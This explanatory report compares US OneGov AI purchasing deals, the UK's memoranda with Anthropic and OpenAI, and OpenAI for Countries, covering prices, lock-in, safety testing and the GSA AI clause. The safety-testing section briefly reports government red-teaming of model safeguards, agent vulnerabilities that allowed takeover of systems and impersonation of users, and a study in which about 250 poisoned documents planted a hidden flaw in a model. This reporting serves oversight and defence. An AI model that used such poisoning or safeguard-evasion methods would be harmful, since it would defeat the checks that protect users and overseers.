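# US OneGov AI deals compared with the UK's memoranda and OpenAI for Countries

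## Three kinds of agreement and what each binds the parties to

In 2025, the US government made OneGov deals with the American companies OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). The UK government signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. That same year, OpenAI began offering partnerships to governments around the world under the name OpenAI for Countries.

The documents have little in common, although the parties used the words "partnership" and "agreement" freely. The US deals offer special prices in a government purchasing catalogue, and an agency that orders at one of those prices enters a contract. The UK papers are memoranda of understanding, which are signed statements of shared intentions with no legal force. OpenAI for Countries started as a general offer on the company's website, and no state was yet a party to it.

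### How a OneGov deal works

The General Services Administration (GSA) is the US federal government's central purchasing agency. Its main instrument is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. GSA says sales through the schedule exceeded $52.5 billion in the 2025 financial year. According to GSA's archived *Frequently Asked Questions*, a schedule contract fixes prices and terms but leaves the quantity open, and agencies order directly from the contractor. Federal purchasing rules call these contracts "Federal Supply Schedules", and GSA treats the two names as interchangeable.

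OneGov, a programme GSA began in 2025, builds on this catalogue. Agencies used to negotiate separately for the same software and often paid different prices. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates once with the manufacturer, and every federal agency may buy on the agreed terms.

The ChatGPT deal first required the product to be on the schedule. GSA had added it in June 2024, according to *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) ruling on a rival company's complaint. The listing was in the schedule contract of Carahsoft, a reseller that carries products from more than 300 other companies. GSA and OpenAI then agreed on a nominal price of $1 per agency for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the edition for organisations. To put the price into effect, GSA modified Carahsoft's contract and revised its price list. Agencies could then order ChatGPT at $1, and Carahsoft told buyers that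 they had to do so through the schedule.

The agency's order is still an ordinary purchase. GSA states in the buyers' Q&A on its *OneGov IT* page that its agreements carry no exemption from the usual ordering rules. Agencies must still obtain quotes and document their choice.

GSA made three such deals in August 2025. On 5 August it announced that it had added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule, although ChatGPT had already been on Carahsoft's contract for more than a year. It announced the OpenAI price the next day. The Anthropic deal came on 12 August, also at $1, and GSA opened it to Congress and the courts as well as to executive agencies. GSA directed those two branches to order through their own contract arrangements instead of the schedule. On 21 August GSA (2025) added Google's "Gemini for Government" at $0.47 per agency.

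Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells its own AI tools through the same Carahsoft contract, filed the protest that led to the GAO ruling. It argued that an unlimited licence for $1 was out of line with commercial practice and risked lock-in, where switching suppliers becomes too costly or disruptive. It asked GAO to have the $1 arrangement terminated. GAO dismissed the protest on 18 December 2025 without ruling on those arguments, because a change to an existing contract's price list is contract administration, which GAO does not generally review. GAO makes an exception for changes that go beyond the scope of the original contract, but only an actual or prospective bidder may invoke it, and Ask Sage was just a supplier to Carahsoft. On the same day, GAO dismissed the company's protest against the Claude price in the same way, in a second decision also called *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025).

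The two rulings establish that the contract GSA modified was with Carahsoft, a reseller, so the "agreement with OpenAI" in the press release reached agencies as an item on Carahsoft's price list. The rulings leave open whether the prices were fair. GSA describes its use of resellers as transitional and intends to move such offers to direct contracts with manufacturers over time.

### The two UK memoranda

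The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is the British party to both memoranda, each of which takes a few minutes to read. Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State, signed the first with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 13 February 2025. The second, with OpenAI, followed on 21 July.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has three sections. Section I is a preamble about the potential of AI. Section II contains the main project, in which DSIT and Anthropic "are collaborating to explore" how AI tools could improve the way citizens reach government information and services online. Privacy, public trust and responsiveness to public needs are to guide the work. The same section continues Anthropic's research with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Section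 III is a list of subjects that the parties intend to look into later:

- the use of AI in science;
- the supply chain for advanced AI and the UK's future infrastructure;
- support for start-ups and universities;
- Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on data about how people use its models.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is wider than the Anthropic memorandum. Its first section is again a preamble, but it ties the partnership to the government's goal of "sovereign AI". Under section 2, on adoption, OpenAI and DSIT will look for ways to use advanced models across government and business. Possible fields include justice, defence and security, and education technology, none of which appears in the Anthropic text. Under section 3, on infrastructure, which the Anthropic memorandum covers in a single line, OpenAI will help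 DSIT "identify potential routes" to the priorities in the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. It may also explore taking part in AI Growth Zones, the areas the government sets aside for data centres. Section 4 covers the exchange of technical information, including an expanded partnership with AISI.

Neither text contains a price, a quantity or a deadline, and the verbs in both are weak. The OpenAI memorandum uses "will" for identifying, collaborating and improving understanding, but lists nearly every concrete activity after "may include". A few meetings would satisfy most of the memorandum's terms. OpenAI (2025) openly described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

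Both memoranda close with the same two sentences. In the first, the parties declare the document "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", which protects existing contracts. That had some practical meaning in July 2025, because the UK government had already built an advice chatbot for small businesses on OpenAI's technology and was using the technology in Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants. In the second, the parties add that the document does not prejudice future procurement decisions, so DSIT could sign with Anthropic in February and OpenAI in July and still buy from Google, or buy nothing. This freedom is the main attraction of the form for the government, but it leaves DSIT with nothing to enforce if a company loses interest.

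### OpenAI's offer to other governments

OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025 as part of Stargate, the data-centre project that it had announced in January with Oracle and SoftBank. The offer has five elements:

1. OpenAI would help a partner country build data centres on its own territory.
2. It would provide citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture.
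3. It would go on developing security and safety controls for its models, including the physical security of data centres.
4. OpenAI and the country would together raise and spend a national start-up fund, using local capital and OpenAI's own.
5. The country would invest in expanding Stargate worldwide.

The last of these is easy to overlook in a list of benefits because it is a contribution by the partner, which puts money into OpenAI's infrastructure project and so, in the company's words, into "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI would presumably do the third whether or not any country signed. OpenAI also undertook to act "in coordination with the US government", which gives Washington a part in what might look like a deal between a company and a foreign ministry. The launch text gives no sums and names no partner state, but it sets a goal of ten projects with countries or regions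 in a first phase.

A state's agreement with OpenAI may contain only some of the terms in the May 2025 OpenAI for Countries offer, or different ones. OpenAI's memorandum with the UK, which the two parties published less than three months after the offer's launch, also addresses infrastructure and model security. But it does not provide for ChatGPT for the whole population, a joint start-up fund or British investment in Stargate, and neither the memorandum nor OpenAI's announcement of it mentions OpenAI for Countries. Finding out what a government agreed to with OpenAI therefore requires reading the document it signed.

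### Duties, money, breach and exit

The table answers the same four questions about each agreement. The OneGov answers assume that an agency has placed an order, because it owes nothing until then.

| | OneGov deal, after an order | UK memoranda | OpenAI for Countries, general offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do what? | The contractor supplies the product on the listed terms; the agency pays | DSIT and the company intend to explore and exchange information; neither owes a result | Nobody has a duty before a state signs its own agreement |
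| What money moves? | At first $1 or $0.47 per agency, plus any extras; charges for actual use under the later OpenAI and Anthropic deals | None | None; the offer foresees a joint fund and investment in Stargate |
| What would be a breach? | Failure to supply or to pay | Nothing that a court would enforce | Nothing |
| How can a side leave? | The order expires, or GSA removes the product from the schedule | Either side stops taking part | A state declines, or OpenAI withdraws the offer |

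OneGov is clearly the strongest of the three, but it binds the government less than the phrase "governmentwide agreement" suggests. GSA promises suppliers access to agencies, and each agency decides whether to buy. Suppliers take on most of the obligations. In the first deal, OpenAI was to provide the product for a year, unlimited use of its advanced models for a further 60 days, and training materials.

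The successor deals have the same structure. In September 2026 GSA announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI that has no minimum order or spending commitment, and OpenAI tells agencies that each one places and funds its own order. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) describes a new agreement of 27 October that also has no minimum spend. OpenAI seems to have taken on more obligations than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post based on GSA's own summary, the company must give GSA data on usage and savings, accept a progress review after one year and honour "most-favored pricing", which normally means that no comparable customer gets a better price. The agreement also incorporates GSA's terms for AI, and Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) reported that GSA has since issued a general contract clause on AI.

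An agency normally leaves a OneGov deal by letting its order expire. Every ChatGPT order under the first offer ended on 30 September 2026, regardless of when the agency had started, and none renewed automatically. The agency pays nothing to end the agreement, but moving off the product may be expensive. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, whom FedScoop quoted in August 2026, attributed the expense to "unwinding months of institutional dependency".

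Anthropic's deal faced a harsher test when it was about six months old. On 27 February 2026, during a dispute between the company and the Pentagon, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. In response, GSA removed the company from the schedule, and Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing arm, said the OneGov deal had been terminated, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). On 26 March a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction that paused the directive, and on 3 April GSA withdrew its announcement and restored Anthropic to its earlier position.

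The episode shows that the US government could, in practice, drop a supplier from its catalogue on the day it decided to, and that only a court order brought the supplier back. The contract should not get the credit, because the injunction was aimed at a presidential order covering all agencies, and GSA's statement does not connect the injunction with the OneGov terms. A British minister could abandon a memorandum with even less procedure, since there would be no listing to cancel and no order to terminate.

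The American deals are the most binding and the hardest for outsiders to check. The UK government has published both memoranda in full, and OpenAI's general offer is on its website. The public knows the August 2025 American terms only through GSA's press releases and web page, Carahsoft's guides for buyers and GAO's short description of the contract modifications. GSA keeps the sheet with the latest details of each agreement for government users who log in. For the 2026 OpenAI deal, Bot Mutiny found a link to an agreement spreadsheet on GSA's page but did not read the spreadsheet.

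A press release can leave out a limit that changes the deal. GSA announced in August 2025 that the $1 Claude offer would give agencies Anthropic's "frontier models", with continuous updates. Carahsoft's guide repeats the phrase, but its conditions limit access to the base versions of Haiku and Sonnet. This excludes Opus, the largest of the three Claude models Anthropic was selling at the time.

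## Price and access for public servants and citizens

A OneGov deal specifies which public employees may use an AI model, which product they get, for how long, and who pays, while the UK memoranda specify none of these terms. British citizens' access to Claude comes from DSIT's separate decision to have Anthropic help build an assistant for the government's website. Under OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI has announced who uses ChatGPT in several national school systems, but not what it costs.

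### From a dollar to a percentage discount

In August 2025, GSA and the three companies set nominal prices for about a year. All three prices lasted longer, but consumption-based pricing has since replaced two of them. With this pricing, an agency pays for the tokens (pieces of text) that the model reads and writes.

| Product | Nominal price | How long it lasted | Terms in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
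| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | To 30 September 2026 | 50% off metered use until 31 December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | First to 10 August 2026, then to 30 September, then to 31 October | 40% off metered use until January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | First to September 2026, then to 15 November, then to 28 February 2027 | Still $0.47 per agency |

GSA's *Buy SI* price list, last updated on 25 November 2026, gives the current terms. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI.

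OpenAI has raised its price but opened the offer to many more public bodies. In February 2026 GSA listed ChatGPT at $1 for the executive branch only. The new deal is also open to Congress, the courts, and state, local and tribal governments. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that, by OpenAI's count, the deal extends access to about 23 million people. OpenAI also waives its usual fee of $15 per user per month. Its sign-up page, *A new offer for US government organizations*, limits the discount to "eligible first-party usage", which presumably excludes some use through other companies' services. GSA's press release omits this condition.

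Anthropic's 40% discount covers Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the API, which lets an agency's own software use the model. State, local, tribal and territorial governments also qualify.

Google has extended its promotional offer for Gemini, delaying the move to per-user pricing. The offer lapsed on Sunday 15 November, and GSA posted the extension two days later (Will, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, 2026). Carahsoft tells Gemini customers that they must renew at a per-user price once the promotion ends (FedScoop, *OneGov AI deals are ending*, 2026).

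The $1 price did not cover credit packs for advanced models or support bundles priced by the number of users, which agencies could add, according to Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*. Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* that GSA's own AI platform, USAi, was free to agencies until September 2026. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage costs.

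Reports disagree about whether Claude's nominal $1 price was per agency or per user. GSA (2025) announced it as $1 per agency. In the trade press a year later, Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, and Robles (2026), in *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*, gave it as "$1 per user". The difference is $999 for an agency with 1,000 users. GSA's version is right. Carahsoft, the only seller of the offer, priced Claude per organisation both in its original terms, *OneGov Initiative*, and in a later guide, *GSA OneGov Initiative*, which covers the months to 30 September 2026. The October extension could have changed the unit, but Will described it as a longer run of the same deal.

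### What an agency of 1,000 users pays

Before August 2025, ChatGPT Enterprise cost $191 per user per year on the schedule, according to a GSA spokesperson quoted in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. A metered bill depends on how much staff use the model, so the last two rows below use an invented figure of $40 of use per user per month at list price.

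| Pricing | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier schedule price | 1,000 × $191 | $191,000 |
| Nominal price | 1 agency × $1 | $1 |
| Metered ChatGPT at 50% off | 1,000 × $40 × 12 × 0.5 | $240,000 |
| Metered Claude at 40% off | 1,000 × $40 × 12 × 0.6 | $288,000 |

On these assumptions, the agency pays more than it did before the promotion, despite the discount. Metered ChatGPT is cheaper than the old subscription if use stays below about $32 per user per month at list price, and for Claude the threshold is about $27. Without OpenAI's waiver, the licence fee of $15 per user per month would add $180,000 a year for 1,000 users.

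Metered bills are harder to predict. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, quoted Tracy Woo of the research firm Forrester, who warned that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. Gartner, another research firm, complained that AI companies do not make clear how they count and bill tokens. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and regularly review their consumption, and OpenAI promises usage estimates and spending controls. But usage limits also restrict access, and agencies now have a reason to ration ordinary use of ChatGPT, which they had little reason to do under the $1 offer.

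### Savings and users

GSA said that by September 2026 OneGov had saved the government about $1.68 billion. It attributed about $1.4 billion of that to AI agreements, which it said had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. It did not give the baseline prices it used. The AI savings work out at $400 per employee, a little more than two ChatGPT subscriptions at the old price of $191. GSA therefore seems to have assumed that agencies would otherwise have bought full-price licences for everyone covered, perhaps for more than one product. If so, the $1.4 billion measures the size of the discount, and agencies would probably have spent much less than that without the agreements.

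The 3.5 million figure counts people who could use a tool, and fewer people did. In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said more than 120 orders had made AI available to about 3.4 million people. OpenAI reported over 1 million users, including those in state and local governments. Anthropic's figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude and that use in federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year, but it did not give the starting number.

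Anthropic put the savings from its new 40% discount at $1 billion, again without giving a baseline. If the $1 billion is the amount taken off list prices, governments would use $2.5 billion worth of Claude and pay $1.5 billion for it. Anthropic would then be expecting a large market, given that federal agencies had been paying a dollar each.

### Do nominal prices buy dependence?

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar, argued in a March 2026 paper that they do. As FedScoop reported it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

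1. A price of a dollar makes a purchase look free of risk, so agencies adopt the tool before they have worked out its long-term cost.
2. Staff then build their habits and projects around it. Tillipman said "I would weep" at having to destroy a Claude account with projects in it.
3. Leaving comes to cost more than a rival's licence, because the agency must also rebuild its working routines.
4. The agency therefore has less to bargain with when the promotion ends.
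5. If it did not secure renewal prices and exit terms at the outset, it must accept what the supplier offers or put up with the disruption.

The lock-in Tillipman describes is behavioural rather than technical. In support, Tillipman cites the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, which already warns against below-cost entry prices. Ask Sage had made a similar case in its 2025 protest, which GAO dismissed without considering the point. The company also said the deals misled agencies about their actual costs, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025).

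Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, responded that agencies had wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition, and that paying for actual use was the next step now that AI was part of regular operations. This is a reasonable point, because an agency can also get locked in by signing a long contract for a tool it has never used. FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) gives it some support, reporting that Geoffrey Sage, a procurement official at NASA, praised OneGov as a way to "prove value" and that Smeltzer said some agencies had used the deals to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA.

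But GSA's answer is hard to reconcile with its savings figure, because an agency that was only trying out ChatGPT would be unlikely to have bought a full-price licence for every employee.

Greg Barbaccia, the outgoing federal chief information officer, had expected the trial period to produce fairer prices, because companies could show agencies how much it cost to serve their usage. He may be right, but a supplier can also see from the same usage data which agencies depend on it most.

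The expiry of the first deals supports part of Tillipman's argument, because agencies learned the new prices very late. GSA announced OpenAI's new prices on 10 September 2026, 20 days before the old offer ended, and Anthropic's on 27 October, four days before its own expired. In August Smeltzer had said only that prices would "eventually increase", which was too vague for an agency to plan a budget, let alone a move to another supplier. Wilkinson wrote in October that agencies were contending with "dependency on promotional pricing".

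The claim that agencies would lose their bargaining power has less support so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered large discounts for more than two years with no minimum spend, and companies have little reason to offer such terms to customers who cannot leave. An agency unwilling to pay for ChatGPT could also order Gemini for $0.47, or Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, for $0.42. These offers expire in February and March 2027 unless GSA extends them. The companies also set the list prices to which the percentage discounts apply, and neither GSA's release on the OpenAI deal nor Anthropic's announcement mentions a cap on those prices. GSA's totals of orders and employees do not show how many agencies stayed with a supplier because they preferred it and how many stayed because leaving was too hard.

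In memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies buying AI to guard against costly dependence on a single vendor, including by attending to data portability and long-term interoperability. GSA cited the memorandum in support of both the 2025 Claude deal and the 2026 OpenAI deal, but did not mention portability or help with switching in either press release. The OpenAI deal incorporates GSA's AI terms, which may cover these matters. On price, the nominal offers served agencies poorly. Carahsoft gave an expiry date but no renewal price in its Claude guides, and promised a per-user price on its Gemini page without stating one. The 2026 deals are better in this respect, since an agency knows its discount until the end of 2028 and can stop buying at any time.

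The Center for Procurement Advocacy has proposed a different remedy, described in Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026). Agencies would use a shared service to reach many models under common security rules and one billing arrangement, and could switch models while keeping their data and software. They would depend less on any one model's maker but more on whoever ran the service.

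### The GOV.UK assistant

OneGov serves government workers, while the main British project to follow the memoranda is for the public. DSIT selected Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website for information and services.

The assistant runs on Claude and is intended first for people looking for work. It will give career advice, help them find training and direct them to services that suit their circumstances. Anthropic describes it as "agentic", meaning it guides a person through a process as well as answering questions. It will remember earlier conversations, and users can control what it keeps or opt out. DSIT plans to test it in phases before any wider release, for which Anthropic gave no date.

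Anthropic called the assistant one of the first major outcomes of its work with DSIT since the memorandum. It did not say what the contract was worth or whether other companies had competed for it. The assistant is presumably publicly funded and free to use. The method of award matters because both sides had declared that the memorandum would not prejudice future procurement. Even if everyone honours that declaration, a company that has spent months exploring a department's needs may have an advantage over its rivals. Only the procurement record could show whether Anthropic had such an advantage here.

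Anthropic's engineers on the project are to work alongside civil servants at the Government Digital Service so that the government can maintain the system without depending on them. That would give DSIT skills that a federal agency does not get by ordering a subscription. It would not by itself make Claude easy to replace, since moving software to another model can take a good deal of work even for a team that knows the software well.

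The British government's small-business chatbot and Humphrey tools, which use OpenAI's technology, predate that company's memorandum, so neither is a result of it.

### Schools and universities under OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI (2026) launched Education for Countries in January 2026 as part of OpenAI for Countries. It offers ministries and university groups access to ChatGPT Edu, along with teacher training and joint research on learning. The first eight partners were Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and the conference of Italian university rectors.

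Estonia had already introduced ChatGPT Edu in its public universities and secondary schools. OpenAI said in January that it had reached more than 30,000 students, educators and researchers there in its first year. In May, OpenAI (2026) reported over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers. It did not explain the difference, but the January count included researchers and the later one may cover only schools. These counts don't measure how the tool affects learning, which the University of Tartu and Stanford are studying among some 20,000 Estonian students. OpenAI has promised to publish the findings.

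Access usually comes in stages, with teachers getting the tools and training first. University students can already use ChatGPT Edu, while high-school students start with small pilots. Kazakhstan is at the teachers' stage. Over 84,000 educators there have completed training, and in the first month 44,000 active users sent 1.5 million prompts. That is about 34 each, or roughly one a day, which suggests regular but fairly light use.

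Other countries have received different things under the same name. In Jordan, more than 1 million students and 100,000 teachers have used an education assistant called Siraj, part of a wider national programme. In Singapore, which joined in May, OpenAI supports tools that the education ministry and the government's technology agency build, such as tools for learning a mother tongue.

All of this is narrower than the version of ChatGPT for citizens that OpenAI originally offered in May 2025. People get access by studying or teaching in a participating system. In its two 2026 announcements, OpenAI did not describe an offer to a country's whole population, give a price, or say how ministries, schools and the company divide the cost.

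## Safety testing and who decides permitted uses

In agreements between governments and AI companies, "safety" can mean three things. In capability testing, a government body examines a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Use limits set what the customer may do with the model. Output and data standards set requirements for the quality of the model's answers and for how the supplier handles the customer's information.

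A government can have one of these without the others. For example, an agency might buy a chatbot that is accurate and never leaks a document, even though nobody outside the company has checked the underlying model for dangerous abilities.

| | Capability testing | Use limits | Output and data standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneGov deals | None; a Commerce Department centre tests models under separate agreements | Set by each contract and, presumably, the supplier's usage policy | Yes, where the GSA AI clause applies |
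| UK memoranda | AISI and the companies intend to work together; AISI gains no right of access | None | None; the OpenAI text lists UK safety standards as a subject to explore |
| OpenAI for Countries, general offer | None | None | OpenAI would keep developing its own controls |

### AISI's work with the two companies

Both UK memoranda give the AI Security Institute (AISI) a role. Anthropic is to continue its existing research with the institute. The OpenAI memorandum is more detailed and says the parties "will collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks", which may include "expanding the existing partnership between OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute". They have in mind a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research and work on safeguards. They also hope to share knowledge of the models' capabilities with other parts of government.

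Neither company promised to show AISI a model before release or to delay a release if AISI found a problem, so AISI depends on their continued consent.

So far the companies have cooperated with AISI. In September 2025 OpenAI described how AISI had tried to get around the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. Anthropic described similar attacks on Claude's safeguards, one of which led the company to restructure part of them. The next month Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on poisoned training data. They found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden flaw in a model, and that the number was nearly the same for small models and ones some 20 times larger. In February 2026 OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment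 Project, which funds outside research on keeping AI systems under control.

This is much more than one would expect from the weak verbs in the memoranda. But the memoranda may not be the reason, since AISI and its American counterpart had already published the results of pre-release tests on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024, before either memorandum existed.

On the same day in February 2025, the UK government announced the Anthropic memorandum and renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Critics saw this as a retreat. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from AISI's remit. Peter Kyle said the institute's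 work would not change and presented the new name as a sharper focus on protecting the public from misuse.

AISI's later work with both companies on misuse and attacks on models supports Kyle's answer about capability testing. But his answer doesn't address the complaint about bias, which the government had openly excluded and neither memorandum covers.

### The Commerce Department's testing agreements

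The US tests AI models' capabilities under agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By late 2026 FedScoop was using the abbreviation CAISSI, apparently for the same centre under a newer name.

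The testing continued after the first name change. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

GSA has not publicly made listing in its catalogue depend on such tests, and the nine-page contract clause on AI that it drafted in early 2026 does not mention the centre. In August 2026, White House officials said the government would review only closed models for security risks, not open ones that anyone can download, according to a New York Times report cited in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

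The US and the UK are more alike in how they test AI models' capabilities than in their purchasing arrangements. In each country, a specialist public body tests models with the companies' agreement, whether or not the government is a customer.

OpenAI for Countries gives a partner state no right to test a model or to see the results of OpenAI's own tests, and no partner is known to have gained either right through the programme. In the launch text, OpenAI promises to keep developing security and safety controls, but it decides what those controls are and whether they are good enough. The UK's testing relationship with OpenAI is older than the programme and separate from it. Many partners would struggle to use a right to test models anyway, because testing for weapons risks requires specialists whom a small education ministry does not employ.

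### The GSA AI clause in three versions

GSA put most of its own safety terms into one standard contract clause, number 552.239-7001, and rewrote it twice in 2026.

GSA released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. It would have required a contractor to license its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system "must not refuse" to produce an output or an analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and the clause would have overridden any conflicting supplier terms. For example, a company's rule against using its model for surveillance would not have restricted lawful government surveillance.

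GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A model may refuse a request because of filters and instructions the company has added around it, or because the company trained it to refuse. Under the draft, a supplier would presumably have had to remove the filters but could have left the trained refusals in place. GSA did not explain how a contracting officer was to tell the two kinds of refusal apart.

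The March draft also contained the "unbiased AI principles" from a July 2025 presidential order. Suppliers were to make "commercial efforts" to ensure a model's answers were truthful and indicated uncertainty, and that the model was a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". If an agency ended a contract because of a breach, the supplier would owe the reasonable cost of taking the system out of service.

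GSA would also have gained some rights to test. Agencies could have run automated checks for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" at any time, and kept their methods secret. But these checks would have covered the product as government staff used it, so they would have come after the purchase. The closest thing to early access was a 30-day trial of a major new version before the old one was withdrawn, and the supplier would have had to make only a "reasonable effort" to provide it.

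Under the data terms, suppliers could not train models on government data, could let their staff see it only where strictly necessary, and had to delete it when the contract ended.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June, which the law firm Crowell & Moring compared with the earlier version in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revision limits the licence to the purposes and scope of each contract or order, and to features the supplier sells commercially. An agency would therefore receive much the same product as other customers, probably with the supplier's usual limits on use. The revision keeps the unbiased AI principles but removes the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. It also gives suppliers written notice and a chance to correct a breach before they become liable for costs.

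GSA had received more than 75 comments on the clause by early August. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for a clearer scope and a phased start. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, wanted GSA to withdraw the clause and argued that the agency had no authority to impose a governmentwide rule. Nvidia warned that the clause would shut out publishers of open models, who have no contact with the government and could not meet the clause's conditions. An industry coalition said contractors could not guarantee a model's neutrality.

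Civil liberties groups also objected to the unbiased AI principles, fearing that officials would use them to put political pressure on suppliers. The companies had objected because they feared making a promise they could not keep.

GSA issued the final wording at the end of September as a "class deviation", a policy that departs from the agency's regulations and takes effect without formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. GSA still plans a formal rule, with another round of public comment, and could rescind the policy before then.

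Most of the neutrality language is gone. Suppliers must now use "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. Suppliers must still report within seven days any change that materially weakens the model's guardrails. The government may still run its own automated checks. It may now suspend use "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension until the supplier dealt with a performance problem. If the government ends a contract for cause, the supplier's share of the removal costs is capped at 25% of the order's value.

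GSA has probably dropped the ban on refusals. Neither Crowell & Moring's comparison of the drafts nor Will's account of the final text mentions it, and it would fit badly with a licence to use a product as the company normally sells it. The clause still overrides a supplier's conflicting terms, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), but a usage policy conflicts with the clause only on matters the clause covers.

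Reactions to the final text were mostly favourable. Jessica Tillipman responded "Hallelujah", according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still worried about the checks for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that officials could interpret in very different ways. If asked, suppliers must also document how they test against the unbiased AI principles, even though GSA has deleted the list of those principles from the clause.

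McSherry's worry is reasonable, since an agency may now suspend a model without showing that anything is wrong with it. The added power is fairly small, however, because agencies never had to order from a particular supplier.

### The AI terms in OpenAI's 2026 deal

GSA announced in September 2026 that OpenAI's new agreement included its "AI terms and conditions", which are meant "to help safeguard government data", according to the announcement as quoted by Bot Mutiny. GSA did not list the terms in the announcement.

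They are most likely a version of the GSA AI clause. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, used the same name for the clause in October, praising "GSA's final AI terms and conditions" in comments to Will. But GSA announced the OpenAI deal on 10 September, more than two weeks before it issued the final wording, so the parties may have agreed to something closer to the June draft. The difference would matter to OpenAI because the June text would require it to develop and monitor its models in line with the unbiased AI principles. According to Wiley, GSA planned to add the final clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November. Agencies ordering ChatGPT through the schedule should then get the final wording.

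If this reading is right, the terms cover data handling, accuracy and the government's checks on the product it has bought. None of the versions GSA published gives the government a right to test OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities before release.

### Anthropic's removal and return

Anthropic lost its place in the catalogue because of a dispute over use limits. It had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeal court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept that language. The company refused on 26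 February.

Events then moved quickly:

- On 27 February, after President Trump's directive to all agencies, GSA removed Anthropic from USAi as well as from the schedule.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.
- On 26 March the federal court in California paused the directive. GSA then put Anthropic back on the schedule and said it would offer the company's models in GSA's own chat tool.
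- In August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The ruling blocked the government-wide ban and struck down one of two risk designations.
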